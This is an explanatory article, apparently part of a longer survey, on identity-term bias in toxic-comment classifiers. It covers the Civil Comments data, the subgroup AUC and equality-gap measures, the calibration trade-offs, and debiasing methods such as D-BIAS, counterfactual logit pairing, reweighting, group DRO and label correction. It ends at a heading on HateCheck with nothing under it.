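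Jigsaw had crowd workers label about 1.8 million of these comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least ten people rated each comment and more than 100 rated some of them. A comment's toxicity value is the share of raters who found it toxic, and researchers usually treat a value of at least 0.5 as toxic. The raters didn't see the comment the writer was replying to, so they may have misjudged some sarcasm and quarrels.

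For about 450,000 comments, workers also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Their answers describe whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. These comments are not a random sample, because Jigsaw used earlier models to preselect some of them so that workers would often see mentions of identity.

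Overall, 8.00% of the comments were toxic. The share was 28.38% for comments mentioning gay or lesbian people, 22.77% for heterosexual people, 21.29% for transgender people, 15.03% for men and 13.68% for women. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which also used the data, points out that toxic comments don't necessarily attack the group they mention. For example, a comment that defends gay people and calls a politician an idiot counts toward the 28.38%.

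### Five measures and eight comments

Borkan and colleagues' solution was to report the parts of pinned AUC separately. The background is now the comments that don't mention the group, and "positive" means toxic:

$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = A(D_g^-, D_g^+)$$

$$\text{BPSN AUC} = A(D_g^-, D^+)$$

$$\text{BNSP AUC} = A(D^-, D_g^+)$$

Subgroup AUC measures how well the model separates toxic from harmless comments among those that mention the group. The background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. If it is low, the model will produce false positives for the group at many thresholds. The background-negative subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless ones that don't. If it is low, the model will miss abuse that mentions the group.

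The two average equality gaps (AEGs) compare comments that have the same label. Writing $s$ for the score of a random comment from a set:

$$\text{Positive AEG} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P\big(s(D^+) > s(D_g^+)\big)$$

$$\text{Negative AEG} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P\big(s(D^-) > s(D_g^-)\big)$$

Both gaps run from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value above zero means the group's comments tend to score higher than equally toxic or equally harmless comments about other things. (The paper also defines the gap as an area between two curves. As printed, that formula has the opposite sign, but the published results follow the version above.) None of the five measures needs a threshold or depends on the share of a group's comments that are toxic.

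Here are eight invented comments with invented scores:

| Comment | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks, that helps | harmless | 0.05 |
| The council meets on Monday | harmless | 0.15 |
| What a stupid article | toxic | 0.60 |
| Shut up, you idiot | toxic | 0.80 |
| I am a gay man | harmless | 0.65 |
| My gay son starts college today | harmless | 0.70 |
| Gay people disgust me | toxic | 0.75 |
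| I hate all gay people | toxic | 0.95 |

Among the four comments about gay people, both toxic ones score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is a perfect 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1, because the same two toxic comments score far above the first two comments in the table.

The BPSN AUC compares each of the two harmless comments about gay people with each of the two general insults, which makes four pairs. Both harmless comments score below "Shut up, you idiot" but above "What a stupid article". The model ranks two of the four pairs correctly, so the BPSN AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. The negative AEG is 0.5, the highest possible value, and the positive AEG is 0.25.

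A site must set its threshold at 0.60 or lower to catch "What a stupid article", but it will then also flag "I am a gay man". A threshold above 0.70 avoids flagging either harmless comment but misses the insult. The perfect subgroup AUC would be useful only if the site set a separate, higher threshold for comments about gay people.

The AEGs can detect shifts that are too small to disturb the ranking. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulated examples, the group's scores are higher than the background's, but harmless comments almost never score higher than toxic ones. The BPSN AUC is 0.99, while both AEGs are 0.42. But if a group's scores are more spread out than the background's and centred on the same value, the high and low scores cancel out and the AEGs are close to zero, so they miss the difference.

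### Which groups came out worst

On the template sentences, the first version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian". A value below 0.5 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. The subgroup AUCs for these words were all at least 0.98, so a test that only compared sentences containing the same word would have found almost no bias.

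By the sixth version, after Jigsaw had added harmless training text, the three BPSN AUCs were 0.91, 0.84 and 0.98. But the negative AEG for "gay" had only fallen from 0.48 to 0.47, and for "queer" it had risen from 0.28 to 0.38. Harmless sentences with these words still scored higher than other harmless sentences, though they now rarely scored higher than toxic ones.

Both versions did worse on real comments than on templates. Borkan and colleagues found the strongest bias towards toxicity for comments mentioning black, Jewish, and gay or lesbian people, and the weakest for those mentioning men, Christians and Asian people. For comments under 100 characters about gay and lesbian people, the first version's scores for harmless and toxic comments overlapped almost completely.

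The sixth version's improvement on short comments didn't extend to every group. Black and Asian people were among the exceptions, and Jigsaw had added no harmless training text for either. This is fairly good evidence for the usual explanation, since the improvement came where the team had corrected the imbalance, although the two versions may have differed in other ways. Results on comments of all lengths changed much less.

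For the size of the differences, a later test is easier to read. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face unfamiliar data, includes results for DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The researchers trained it on Civil Comments with extra weight on whichever label, toxic or harmless, it was handling worse. We calculated the second and last columns from the published accuracies and group sizes:

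| Group mentioned | Toxic share | False positive rate | False negative rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 27.8% | 20.4% | 57% |
| White | 28% | 26.6% | 21.2% | 54% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 24.0% | 26.3% | 54% |
| Muslim | 23% | 19.3% | 27.9% | 53% |
| Male | 15% | 11.6% | 24.9% | 54% |
| Other religions | 15% | 12.6% | 28.0% | 50% |
| Female | 14% | 10.0% | 26.3% | 54% |
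| Christian | 9% | 7.4% | 30.8% | 49% |

The model wrongly flagged harmless comments mentioning Black people nearly four times as often as those mentioning Christians. Ranking the groups by false positive rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by toxic share, with only "male" and "other religions" out of place. The usual explanation predicts this pattern and would also account for "white" coming second. But eight groups are weak evidence, especially since they overlap. Many comments that mention white people probably mention Black people as well. *WILDS* also warns that comments mentioning some groups may be harder to judge, for instance because annotators disagree about them more often.

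### Combining the measures into one score

In 2019 Jigsaw ran a competition on this dataset on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Vasserman. Borkan and colleagues had argued that any single number would hide important differences, but Jigsaw needed one to rank the teams.

The organisers first combined each of the three AUC measures across groups with a power mean. If $m_g$ is the value for group $g$ and there are $n$ groups, then

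$$M(m) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g} m_g^{-5}\right)^{-1/5}$$

$$\text{Score} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{AUC}_{\text{overall}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,M(\text{Subgroup}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,M(\text{BPSN}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,M(\text{BNSP})$$

The exponent of −5 gives the lowest-scoring groups the most influence. Suppose a model has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight groups and 0.60 for a ninth. The ordinary average is 0.91, but the power mean is 0.83 (our own arithmetic), so a team raises its power mean much more by improving the model's score on the ninth group than on the other eight.

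The contest covered nine groups: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness. Transgender people weren't among them, so a model could misclassify comments about them with almost no effect on its score.

These details come from the code of MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of Kaggle contests for testing AI agents. Its version of the scoring rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before computing the AUCs. In the eight-comment example, all four comments about gay people would round to 1, and the subgroup AUC would fall from 1 to 0.5. This rounding brings back the fixed threshold that Borkan and colleagues designed the measures to avoid. *WILDS* replaced the combined score with a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of group and label, partly because subgroup AUC assumes a site can set a different threshold for each group.

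Duchêne and colleagues used the same power means to compare 16 models, all trained on Civil Comments. Every model with both figures had a lower BPSN value than BNSP value, so the models were more prone to false positives than to missed abuse when a comment mentioned a group. Two convolutional networks, the same broad type as the 2018 classifier, had BPSN values of 0.79 and 0.85. BERT and related pretrained language models had values between 0.87 and 0.90. The newer networks did somewhat better, but still performed worst on comments that mentioned black, gay, Muslim or white people.

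### Calibration and equal error rates

The strongest objection is that the higher scores may be correct. Raters judged comments mentioning Black people toxic more than three times as often as comments mentioning Christians, so a good model should score the former higher on average. On this view, a model should be judged on its calibration, meaning that about 30% of the comments it scores at 0.3 should be toxic, whichever group they mention.

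The DistilBERT results illustrate the objection. When the model flagged a comment, it was right 49% to 57% of the time, depending on the group, even though its false positive rates ranged from 7% to 28%. Its flags were most reliable for comments mentioning Black people, so a moderator who looked only at flagged comments would see no sign of bias against them.

These two standards generally can't both hold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for scores such as those that courts use to predict reoffending. The core of the argument is short. Let $p$ be the share of a group's comments that are toxic (its base rate), $a$ the average score of its toxic comments and $b$ the average score of its harmless ones. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals $p$:

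$$p = pa + (1-p)\,b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{b}{1-a} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for two groups, the left side is too, so $p$ must also be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes the same conflict for yes-or-no decisions. If a model catches the same share of toxic comments in two groups, and the same share of its flags are correct, its false positive rates must be proportional to $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of a group's comments that are toxic. This value is 0.46 for comments mentioning Black people and 0.10 for those mentioning Christians, so by our arithmetic the false positive rate for comments mentioning Black people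 would have to be about 4.4 times the rate for those mentioning Christians. The actual ratio was 3.8. Unequal false positive rates on real comments are therefore, on their own, weak evidence that a model misreads a group's name.

But calibration only concerns averages, so a model can be calibrated without using the rest of the comment. A score of 0.58 for every Wikipedia comment containing "gay" is calibrated, but it is wrong for "I am a gay man". Kleinberg and colleagues note that the harmless members of a higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The objection is also weak for counterfactual pairs in which both sentences are plainly harmless.

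The exception for perfect prediction matters more here than in court, because most of what makes a comment toxic is in its text, while nobody can know for certain whether a defendant will reoffend. As a model gets better at using the rest of the sentence, it relies less on the base rate, and the conflict shrinks. It won't disappear, because raters disagree about many comments. If raters also tend to overrate the toxicity of comments that mention certain groups, the base rates are too high, and a model calibrated to them would overrate those comments too.

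Base rates of toxicity also differ between sites. About 58% of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 28% of the Civil Comments that mention gay or lesbian people. For "black", the rate was lower on Wikipedia, at about 11%, than in the version of Civil Comments used by *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), where it was 28%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the Wikipedia count includes comments about black cars and black holes, but the differences are large. A model calibrated on one site would be badly calibrated on the other, and worse still on a forum for gay readers, where most uses of "gay" are presumably friendly. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* tests for this problem by reversing the link between group and toxicity after training.

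Differences like these make it more plausible that Perspective's high scores for "black" and "white" in 2017 came from the news-site comments in its training data. In the Civil Comments archive, which also comes from news sites, comments mentioning Black or white people were toxic about as often as comments mentioning gay people.

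## Attempts to train the association out of classifiers

Collecting harmless comments for every group name is expensive, so researchers have tried to weaken the link between group names and toxicity using the comments they already have. They have hidden the names from the model, penalised it for reacting to them, weighted some comments more heavily, and trained it to do better on whichever group it handles worst. Nearly all of these methods reduce false positives for the terms on the researchers' list. Many also make the model miss more abuse of the same groups, and the few tests on unlisted terms showed little improvement.

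### Deleting the words

*Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (2022) found that deleting identity terms from BERT's training data didn't reduce false positives. Panda, Kobren and colleagues replaced about 50 terms in the Wikipedia comments with a blank marker so that the model couldn't learn to treat a word like "gay" as a sign of abuse. They then scored 89,000 template sentences. The false positive rate for sentences containing "gay" or "homosexual" was about 100% with or without deletion. The average rate over all the terms was 7.3% without deletion and 7.7% with it.

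Panda and colleagues suspect that pretraining is responsible. BERT learned from a large amount of text by guessing hidden words from the words around them, so it already connects "gay" with words that tend to appear near it, including insults. When the model then learns from the Wikipedia comments that those insults are toxic, it may partly treat "gay" as toxic too, even though that word is missing from the training comments. In earlier work that they cite, deletion did reduce the bias of a network without pretraining, which fits this explanation.

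Their own method, D-BIAS, therefore also hides the words that keep company with an identity term. For every word $w$ and identity term $a$, it computes a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{nPMI}(w;a) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\ln p(w,a)}$$

Here $p(w)$ and $p(a)$ are the shares of texts that contain each word, and $p(w,a)$ is the share that contain both. The measure is 1 for words that always occur together, 0 for words that occur together as often as they would by chance, and −1 for words that never occur together. If 0.5% of comments contain "gay", 0.2% contain a particular insult, and 0.1% contain both, the two words occur together 100 times as often as they would by chance, and their nPMI is $\ln 100 / \ln 1000 \approx 0.67$.

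D-BIAS hides a word throughout the training data if its nPMI with any identity term reaches a cut-off, which the researchers chose by checking accuracy on separate comments. For "gay", the words with the highest nPMI included several insults as well as "homophobia", "die", "lesbian" and "sexuality".

The average false positive rate on the templates fell to 1.8%. The rate for "homosexual" fell to about 30%. For "gay", the paper gives 38% in the text and about 18% in a chart caption, both reductions of more than 60%. The lower figure is more likely to be right. The model's accuracy on sentences with "gay" was 83%, and half of these sentences are toxic, so its false positive and false negative rates must add up to about 34%. By our own arithmetic, a false positive rate of 18% would mean the model missed about 16% of the toxic sentences. Some increase in misses was unavoidable, because the original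 model flagged every sentence with "gay" and so missed none of the toxic ones. But 16% is a poor result on sentences as blunt as "I hate all gay people".

The researchers found the same pattern in real comments they had held back for testing. The average false positive rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, but average accuracy across the groups also fell, from 90.7% to 89.8%, so the model probably missed more abuse.

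Hiding 30% of all words at random left the average false positive rate on the templates at 7.7%, so the benefit of D-BIAS comes from its choice of words. A milder version, which hid associated words only in comments that mentioned the identity term, lowered the average to 3.8% but did not fix the problem for "gay" and "homosexual". The researchers tested the same terms they had used to choose the hidden words, so the results don't show whether the method helped with other group names.

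Deletion is more effective when developers also remove the words from the comments being scored. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) replaced every listed identity term with the same placeholder, both in training and in scoring, a method they call "blindness". Two sentences that differ only in a listed term then get the same score. But the model learned to associate the placeholder with harmful comments, and scored it 0.54 on its own. "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.61, while "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag both.

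### Penalising different scores within a pair

Garg and colleagues proposed counterfactual logit pairing as an alternative. The model still sees the identity terms, but it pays a penalty in training whenever swapping one for another changes the score. If $J$ is the ordinary training loss, $g(x)$ the log-odds that the model gives to comment $x$, and $x'$ a copy of the comment with its identity terms swapped at random, the new loss is

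$$\sum_x J(x) + \lambda \sum_x \big|g(x) - g(x')\big|$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The scores of 0.98 and 0.02 for the sentences about gay and straight people correspond to log-odds of about +3.9 and −3.9, so with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is 7.8. The ordinary loss for scoring a harmless comment at 0.98 is only 3.9 (our own arithmetic), so even this setting strongly pushes the model to treat the two words alike.

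The researchers trained convolutional networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, with 35 terms available for swapping, and tested them on comments from another forum. For short harmless comments, swapping a listed term changed the ordinary model's score by 0.140 on average. Logit pairing reduced this change to 0.007 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.002 with $\lambda = 5$, and barely changed the AUC on Wikipedia comments. Adding swapped copies of comments to the training data, with the original labels, reduced it only to 0.127.

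| "Some people are …" | Ordinary model | Placeholder | Swapped copies | Logit pairing ($\lambda = 5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The researchers left 12 terms, including "Christian", out of the swaps to see whether the method would generalise. The score for "Christian" ended up level with the others, but this example makes the method look more effective than it was. Across all 12 terms, the average change in score fell by only 16%, from 0.091 to 0.076, compared with 99% for the terms included in the swaps.

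The method also assumes that both sentences in a pair deserve the same score, which isn't always true. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" isn't. A model that has to score them equally must either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark. Stereotypes cause the same problem, because a claim that attacks one group can be meaningless when it names another.

Garg and colleagues reasoned that such pairs are rarer when the original comment is harmless. A toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it names, but a harmless comment usually stays harmless when the name changes, though not always, as when "white" replaces "black" in a comment about "black power". So they also trained a version that applied the penalty only to harmless comments, hoping that the model could still use group names when scoring toxic ones.

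Exempting toxic comments from the penalty didn't keep the model sensitive to the listed terms in those comments. Swapping a listed term in them changed the ordinary model's score by 0.241 on average, but changed the penalized model's score by only 0.029. The penalized model had satisfied the penalty by giving all the listed terms almost the same internal representation, so it can't tell "That's so gay" from "That's so straight".

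The model with $\lambda = 5$ missed 83 toxic comments containing identity terms that the ordinary model had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary model had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 belonged to pairs whose labels should differ. Such pairs don't account for the other 56, about two thirds of the new misses. Misses also became less even across groups. The average difference between two terms in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 8 to 11 percentage points, while the corresponding difference for harmless comments fell from 8 to 4.

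### Penalising the importance of a group name

A model needs the word "Muslim" to recognise some hate against Muslims, but it shouldn't count the word as evidence by itself. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to build this distinction into training. They measured a word's importance by removing it and seeing how far the score falls:

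$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big]$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", and $x \setminus w$ is the same post with $w$ blanked out. The average runs over many versions of the post in which a language model has filled in different words around $w$. This step is meant to separate the effect of the word itself from the effect of its combination with its neighbours. The training loss then includes a penalty on the importance of every listed group name in the post:

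$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w)^2$$

The simplest classifier adds about 2.5 to the log-odds for "gay", so by our own arithmetic the penalty at $\alpha = 1$ would be about 6 each time the word appears. A model that reacted to "gay" only alongside expressions of contempt could in principle avoid most of the penalty.

The researchers trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. About 8% of the posts were hateful. They took 25 group names from the words a simpler model relied on most. To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing these names and assumed that the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations. We calculated the two columns of errors below from the published accuracy and recall, which are averages over ten training runs.

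| Training | Articles wrongly flagged | Hateful Gab posts missed | Gab flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 33% | 70% |
| Names deleted | 10% | 40% | 68% |
| Penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 17% | 31% | 70% |
| Penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 10% | 31% | 64% |

Deleting the names worked better here than in the D-BIAS experiment, presumably because Kennedy and colleagues deleted them from the test texts too. But it made the model miss more hate. The stronger penalty reduced false positives on the articles just as much without increasing the share of hateful posts missed. That share varied by several points between training runs, so the improvement from 33% to 31% may be chance.

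As the last column shows, false positives among the 1,214 harmless Gab posts in the test set rose with the stronger penalty, from about 107 to about 143 (our own arithmetic). The model made fewer mistakes on news articles that name a group but more on ordinary posts from Gab, the site it was trained on. With the penalty, it relied more on words such as "poisoned" and "infection", which do occur in dehumanising language, but also on "stayed" and "ought", which look like new accidental associations.

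On a second collection, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the stronger penalty lowered false positives on the news articles from 8% to 5%, and the classifier still missed 46% of the hate. Kennedy and colleagues don't break down the missed hate by target. They also chose the news articles using the same names they penalised, so they didn't test the penalty's effect on other names.

### Giving comments different weights

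Dixon and colleagues balanced the Wikipedia data by adding harmless passages. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, did it by changing how much each existing comment counts. They found 868 comments containing "gay" in the full collection, of which 57.4% were toxic. For a comment with label $y$ and identity term $z$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y \mid z)}$$

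where $Q(y)$ is the share of all comments with that label and $P(y \mid z)$ is the share among comments with that term. With our estimates from the published word frequencies, a toxic share of 57.6% for "gay" and 9.6% overall, the weights are:

$$w_{\text{toxic}} = \frac{0.096}{0.576} \approx 0.17, \qquad w_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{0.904}{0.424} \approx 2.1$$

Training multiplies each comment's loss by its weight. Of every 1,000 comments containing "gay", the 576 toxic ones then count as 96 and the 424 harmless ones as 904. This makes the weighted toxic share 9.6%, the balance that the added passages were meant to achieve.

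The justification starts from an imaginary collection in which toxicity is equally common whichever group a comment mentions. The real collection is a skewed selection from it. Let $s(y,z)$ be the chance that a comment with label $y$ and term $z$ gets selected, and $\bar{s}$ the average chance. If the selection leaves the frequency of each term unchanged, then

$$P(y \mid z) = Q(y)\,\frac{s(y,z)}{\bar{s}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{\bar{s}}{s(y,z)}$$

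So the weight exactly undoes the selection, and the average weighted loss on the real comments equals the average loss on the imaginary ones.

Reweighting only works if the harmless comments with "gay" that are in the data resemble the ones that are missing. That's doubtful for Wikipedia's discussion pages, where people mostly talk about editing articles. If hardly anyone there writes "I am a gay man", doubling the weight of the harmless comments won't add examples of that sentence.

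Even so, weighting did slightly better than adding passages. On the template sentences, the false positive equality difference fell from 7.41 to 4.80 with weighting and to 5.29 with added passages. The false negative equality difference fell from 3.67 to 2.49 with weighting and to 3.07 with added passages. These are averages over ten runs, which confirms that the larger figures in the 2018 paper were totals. The AUC on ordinary comments fell from 0.960 to 0.956.

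The results on Civil Comments were much stronger. The false positive equality difference fell from 3.09 to 0.09, and the overall false positive rate on the templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1%. The model also missed fewer of the toxic template sentences, with the false negative rate falling from 6.8% to 6.1%. But those sentences are easy to recognise, and Zhang and colleagues report no false negative rates for real comments.

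For Civil Comments, raters' judgements of which groups a comment mentions took the place of a word list, so comments without a listed term could count too. There is a small hint, from only one word, that the benefit spread further. The false negative rate for "old" moved closer to the average, although the raters' list had no category for age.

A more basic objection is that the imaginary collection is the wrong target. If 58% of the comments containing "gay" on a site are toxic, a model trained with these weights will score unclear comments containing the word too low. Calibration again conflicts with equal error rates, and weighting favours equal error rates. The case for weighting is strongest when the model will be used on a site where "gay" is mostly a friendly or neutral word.

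### Training for the worst-performing group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do badly on a small group at little cost. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}_\theta(x,y) \mid g\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. In practice, the training procedure keeps increasing the weight of the groups with the highest losses.

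*WILDS* tests this on Civil Comments, taking a model's lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, which are the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each of eight identities. These were the original results for DistilBERT in 2020:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments | 89.8% | 69.2% |
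| Group DRO, toxic and harmless | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Group DRO, also split by mentions of Black people | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Almost all of the improvement came from showing the model equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, regardless of identity. This helped because the ordinary model's main weakness was missing toxic comments. For example, it caught only 57% of those that mention "other religions". Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and showing the model more of them generally raises its toxicity scores, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Worst-group accuracy can therefore improve without weakening the model's association between identity and toxicity.

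With group DRO on the two labels, the model still wrongly flagged harmless comments mentioning Black people more often than those mentioning any other group. So the researchers also split the training data by whether a comment mentions Black people. Accuracy improved slightly for comments that do, but fell for some groups the split didn't account for, including harmless comments mentioning LGBTQ people.

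Recent results are only a little higher. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% with BERT and 72.1% with the related model RoBERTa, up from 59.0% and 55.7% with ordinary training. That is about two points above the best result from 2020, and the BERT figure varied by about two points between training runs. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes a test that is not comparable because it uses only four groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the eight identities. In such a test, good results for the other identities can hide a problem with one. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran that paper's method on the 16 groups, it reached about 67%.

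What is new in their work is that nobody had to write a list of identity terms or label which groups a comment mentions. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads 5,000 comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that can check any comment.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are linked to toxicity or harmlessness in two separate parts of the data.
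3. GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove a pattern without changing their label, which shows whether the classifier's score depends on it.
4. The researchers retrain only the classifier's last layer, on comments in which each pattern is equally common among toxic and harmless examples.

Ten patterns passed the statistical test. Six contained identity terms, covering six of the eight identities in the benchmark, all except male and female. By contrast, a search for the ten single words most strongly linked to toxicity found only insults. The pattern search partly achieves the automatic discovery of affected terms that Dixon and colleagues had hoped for, but it could still miss a group that rarely appears in the 5,000 comments.

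The same patterns worked less well with a method called product of experts. This method trains a small model on the suspicious patterns alone, trains the main model alongside it so that the main model gains little by repeating the small model's predictions, and then discards the small model. With the *UNMASK* patterns, the main model was more accurate on harmless comments for all eight identities than with the ten insults, but less accurate on toxic comments for all eight. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that suppressing the link between identity and toxicity more heavily lowers false positives but lets through more abuse of the same groups.

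### Correcting the labels instead

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) argues that methods like these are often aimed at the wrong problem. The researchers trained RoBERTa on a collection of 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them labelled toxic. They measured false positives separately for plain group names, for slurs and other possibly offensive group names, and for swear words that don't refer to a group.

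They tried a version of product of experts, and they also tried training on selected thirds of the data. The "hardest" third contains tweets whose correct label a model kept doubting during training, and the "easiest" third contains those it got right with confidence. These are some of the false positive rates:

| Training | Group names | Slurs | Swear words | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
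| Ordinary | 10.2% | 85.7% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Product of experts, all three word types | 11.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% | 90.4% |
| Random third | 9.3% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 94.1% |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 85.7% | 62.0% | 94.5% |
| Easiest third | 5.9% | 83.3% | 60.3% | 94.0% |

Product of experts reduced false positives for swear words but not for plain group names, partly because there was little association with group names to remove. Only 4.4% of the training tweets contained a group name, and a small model that used only these names was right 63% of the time. Calling every tweet harmless would do equally well (our own arithmetic). Swear words do help identify toxic tweets, so discouraging the model from using them lowered its overall accuracy.

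The results for the easiest third don't fit the usual explanation well. Group names had a stronger correlation with toxicity in these tweets than in the full data (0.08 against 0.04), yet the model trained on them had the lowest false positive rate for group names. It achieved this partly by missing more abuse. We roughly estimate from the published figures that the ordinary model missed 9% of the toxic tweets containing group names, compared with 13% for the model trained on the hardest third and 18% for the one trained on the easiest. A weaker correlation in the data therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false positives, and a model can produce fewer of them without being better overall.

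Zhou and colleagues also found many wrong labels in the test data. For example, annotators had marked a tweet whose writer complains about being annoying as toxic, apparently because it contains a mild swear word. The test counts a model as correct when it repeats such a mistake, so a method that fixes the mistake lowers the model's score. Methods that change only the training procedure can't solve this, because they still treat the labels as correct.

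To test the alternative, the researchers corrected some labels on tweets in African American English, which classifiers often give high toxicity scores. They did not do the same for identity terms. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, translate tweets labelled toxic into the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This relabelled 954 of 8,260 tweets, and in a sample of 50 the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes.

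After retraining on the new labels, the false positive rate on tweets in African American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%. The best of the other methods, training on only the hardest third of the examples, reached 13.7%. On a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race, the share the model flagged fell from 12.6% to 10.6% for African American writers and from 7.2% to 6.9% for white writers. This is only modest support for correcting labels, because changing hundreds of them from toxic to harmless should make a model flag fewer of these tweets whether or not the changes are right. The researchers also don't report how much abuse in the dialect the new model missed.

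The method can't be applied directly to group names. A translation should keep a tweet's meaning, but replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" changes what the tweet is about, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The labels on comments containing plain group names may also need little correction, since Google's audit of Perspective's training data found that the toxic labels on such comments were right.

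Wrong labels are a more likely cause of the 85.7% false positive rate for slurs. This list includes words that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, such as "queer" and the n-word, and the annotators saw only the text of each tweet, not the author's profile or the conversation. By our own arithmetic, the published rates fit a test set in which only 14 of the 553 tweets with these words were labelled harmless, and the ordinary model flagged 12 of those 14. With so few, one more or one fewer flagged tweet changes the rate by about seven percentage points. If the annotators mistook a friendly use for abuse, that tweet is among the other 539, where flagging it counts as correct.

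## Reclaimed slurs: drag queens' posts, HateCheck and community annotators

A post greeting "my n-words" is probably friendly when a Black user sends it to friends and probably hostile when a white stranger sends it to a Black user.

A model that reads only the text must give both posts the same score. Suppose that a share $q$ of the people who post a certain sentence belong to the group, that group members mean it hatefully with probability $h_{\text{in}}$, and that outsiders do so with probability $h_{\text{out}}$. The most accurate score is then

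$$P(\text{hateful} \mid \text{text}) = q\,h_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,h_{\text{out}}$$

With made-up values of 70% for $q$, 5% for $h_{\text{in}}$ and 85% for $h_{\text{out}}$, the score is 0.29. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags nobody and misses every hateful use, while at 0.2 it flags everybody and 71% of its flags are wrong. Better training data would make the estimate more reliable, but the model still couldn't distinguish between the speakers. Adding harmless passages, as Dixon and colleagues did for "gay", would only lower the score for everyone who posts the sentence, whatever they mean by it.

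Many posts contain clues that a slur is reclaimed, such as the writer using it about themselves. A model can fail because it doesn't use these clues or because the post has none, and these failures need different remedies.

### Drag queens on Perspective

Linguists who study how LGBTQ people talk describe "mock impoliteness", the trading of friendly insults, which helps people cope with hostility. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) warned in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* that automated tools that disregard this function could silence the people they are meant to protect. They compared Perspective's toxicity scores for tweets by drag queens and by other public figures for the Brazilian research centre InternetLab. Some of the drag queens' accounts had higher average scores than those of well-known white nationalists.

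Perspective is about to close, so the comparison is now of historical interest, but it was always hard to interpret. Perspective defines toxicity in terms of rudeness, so a white nationalist who writes politely can score low. By that definition, a high score for a playful insult isn't clearly a mistake, although it becomes one if a site treats the score as a measure of hate. An account's average score also mixes the effects of swear words, slurs and group names, and separating them requires sentences written for that purpose.

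### HateCheck

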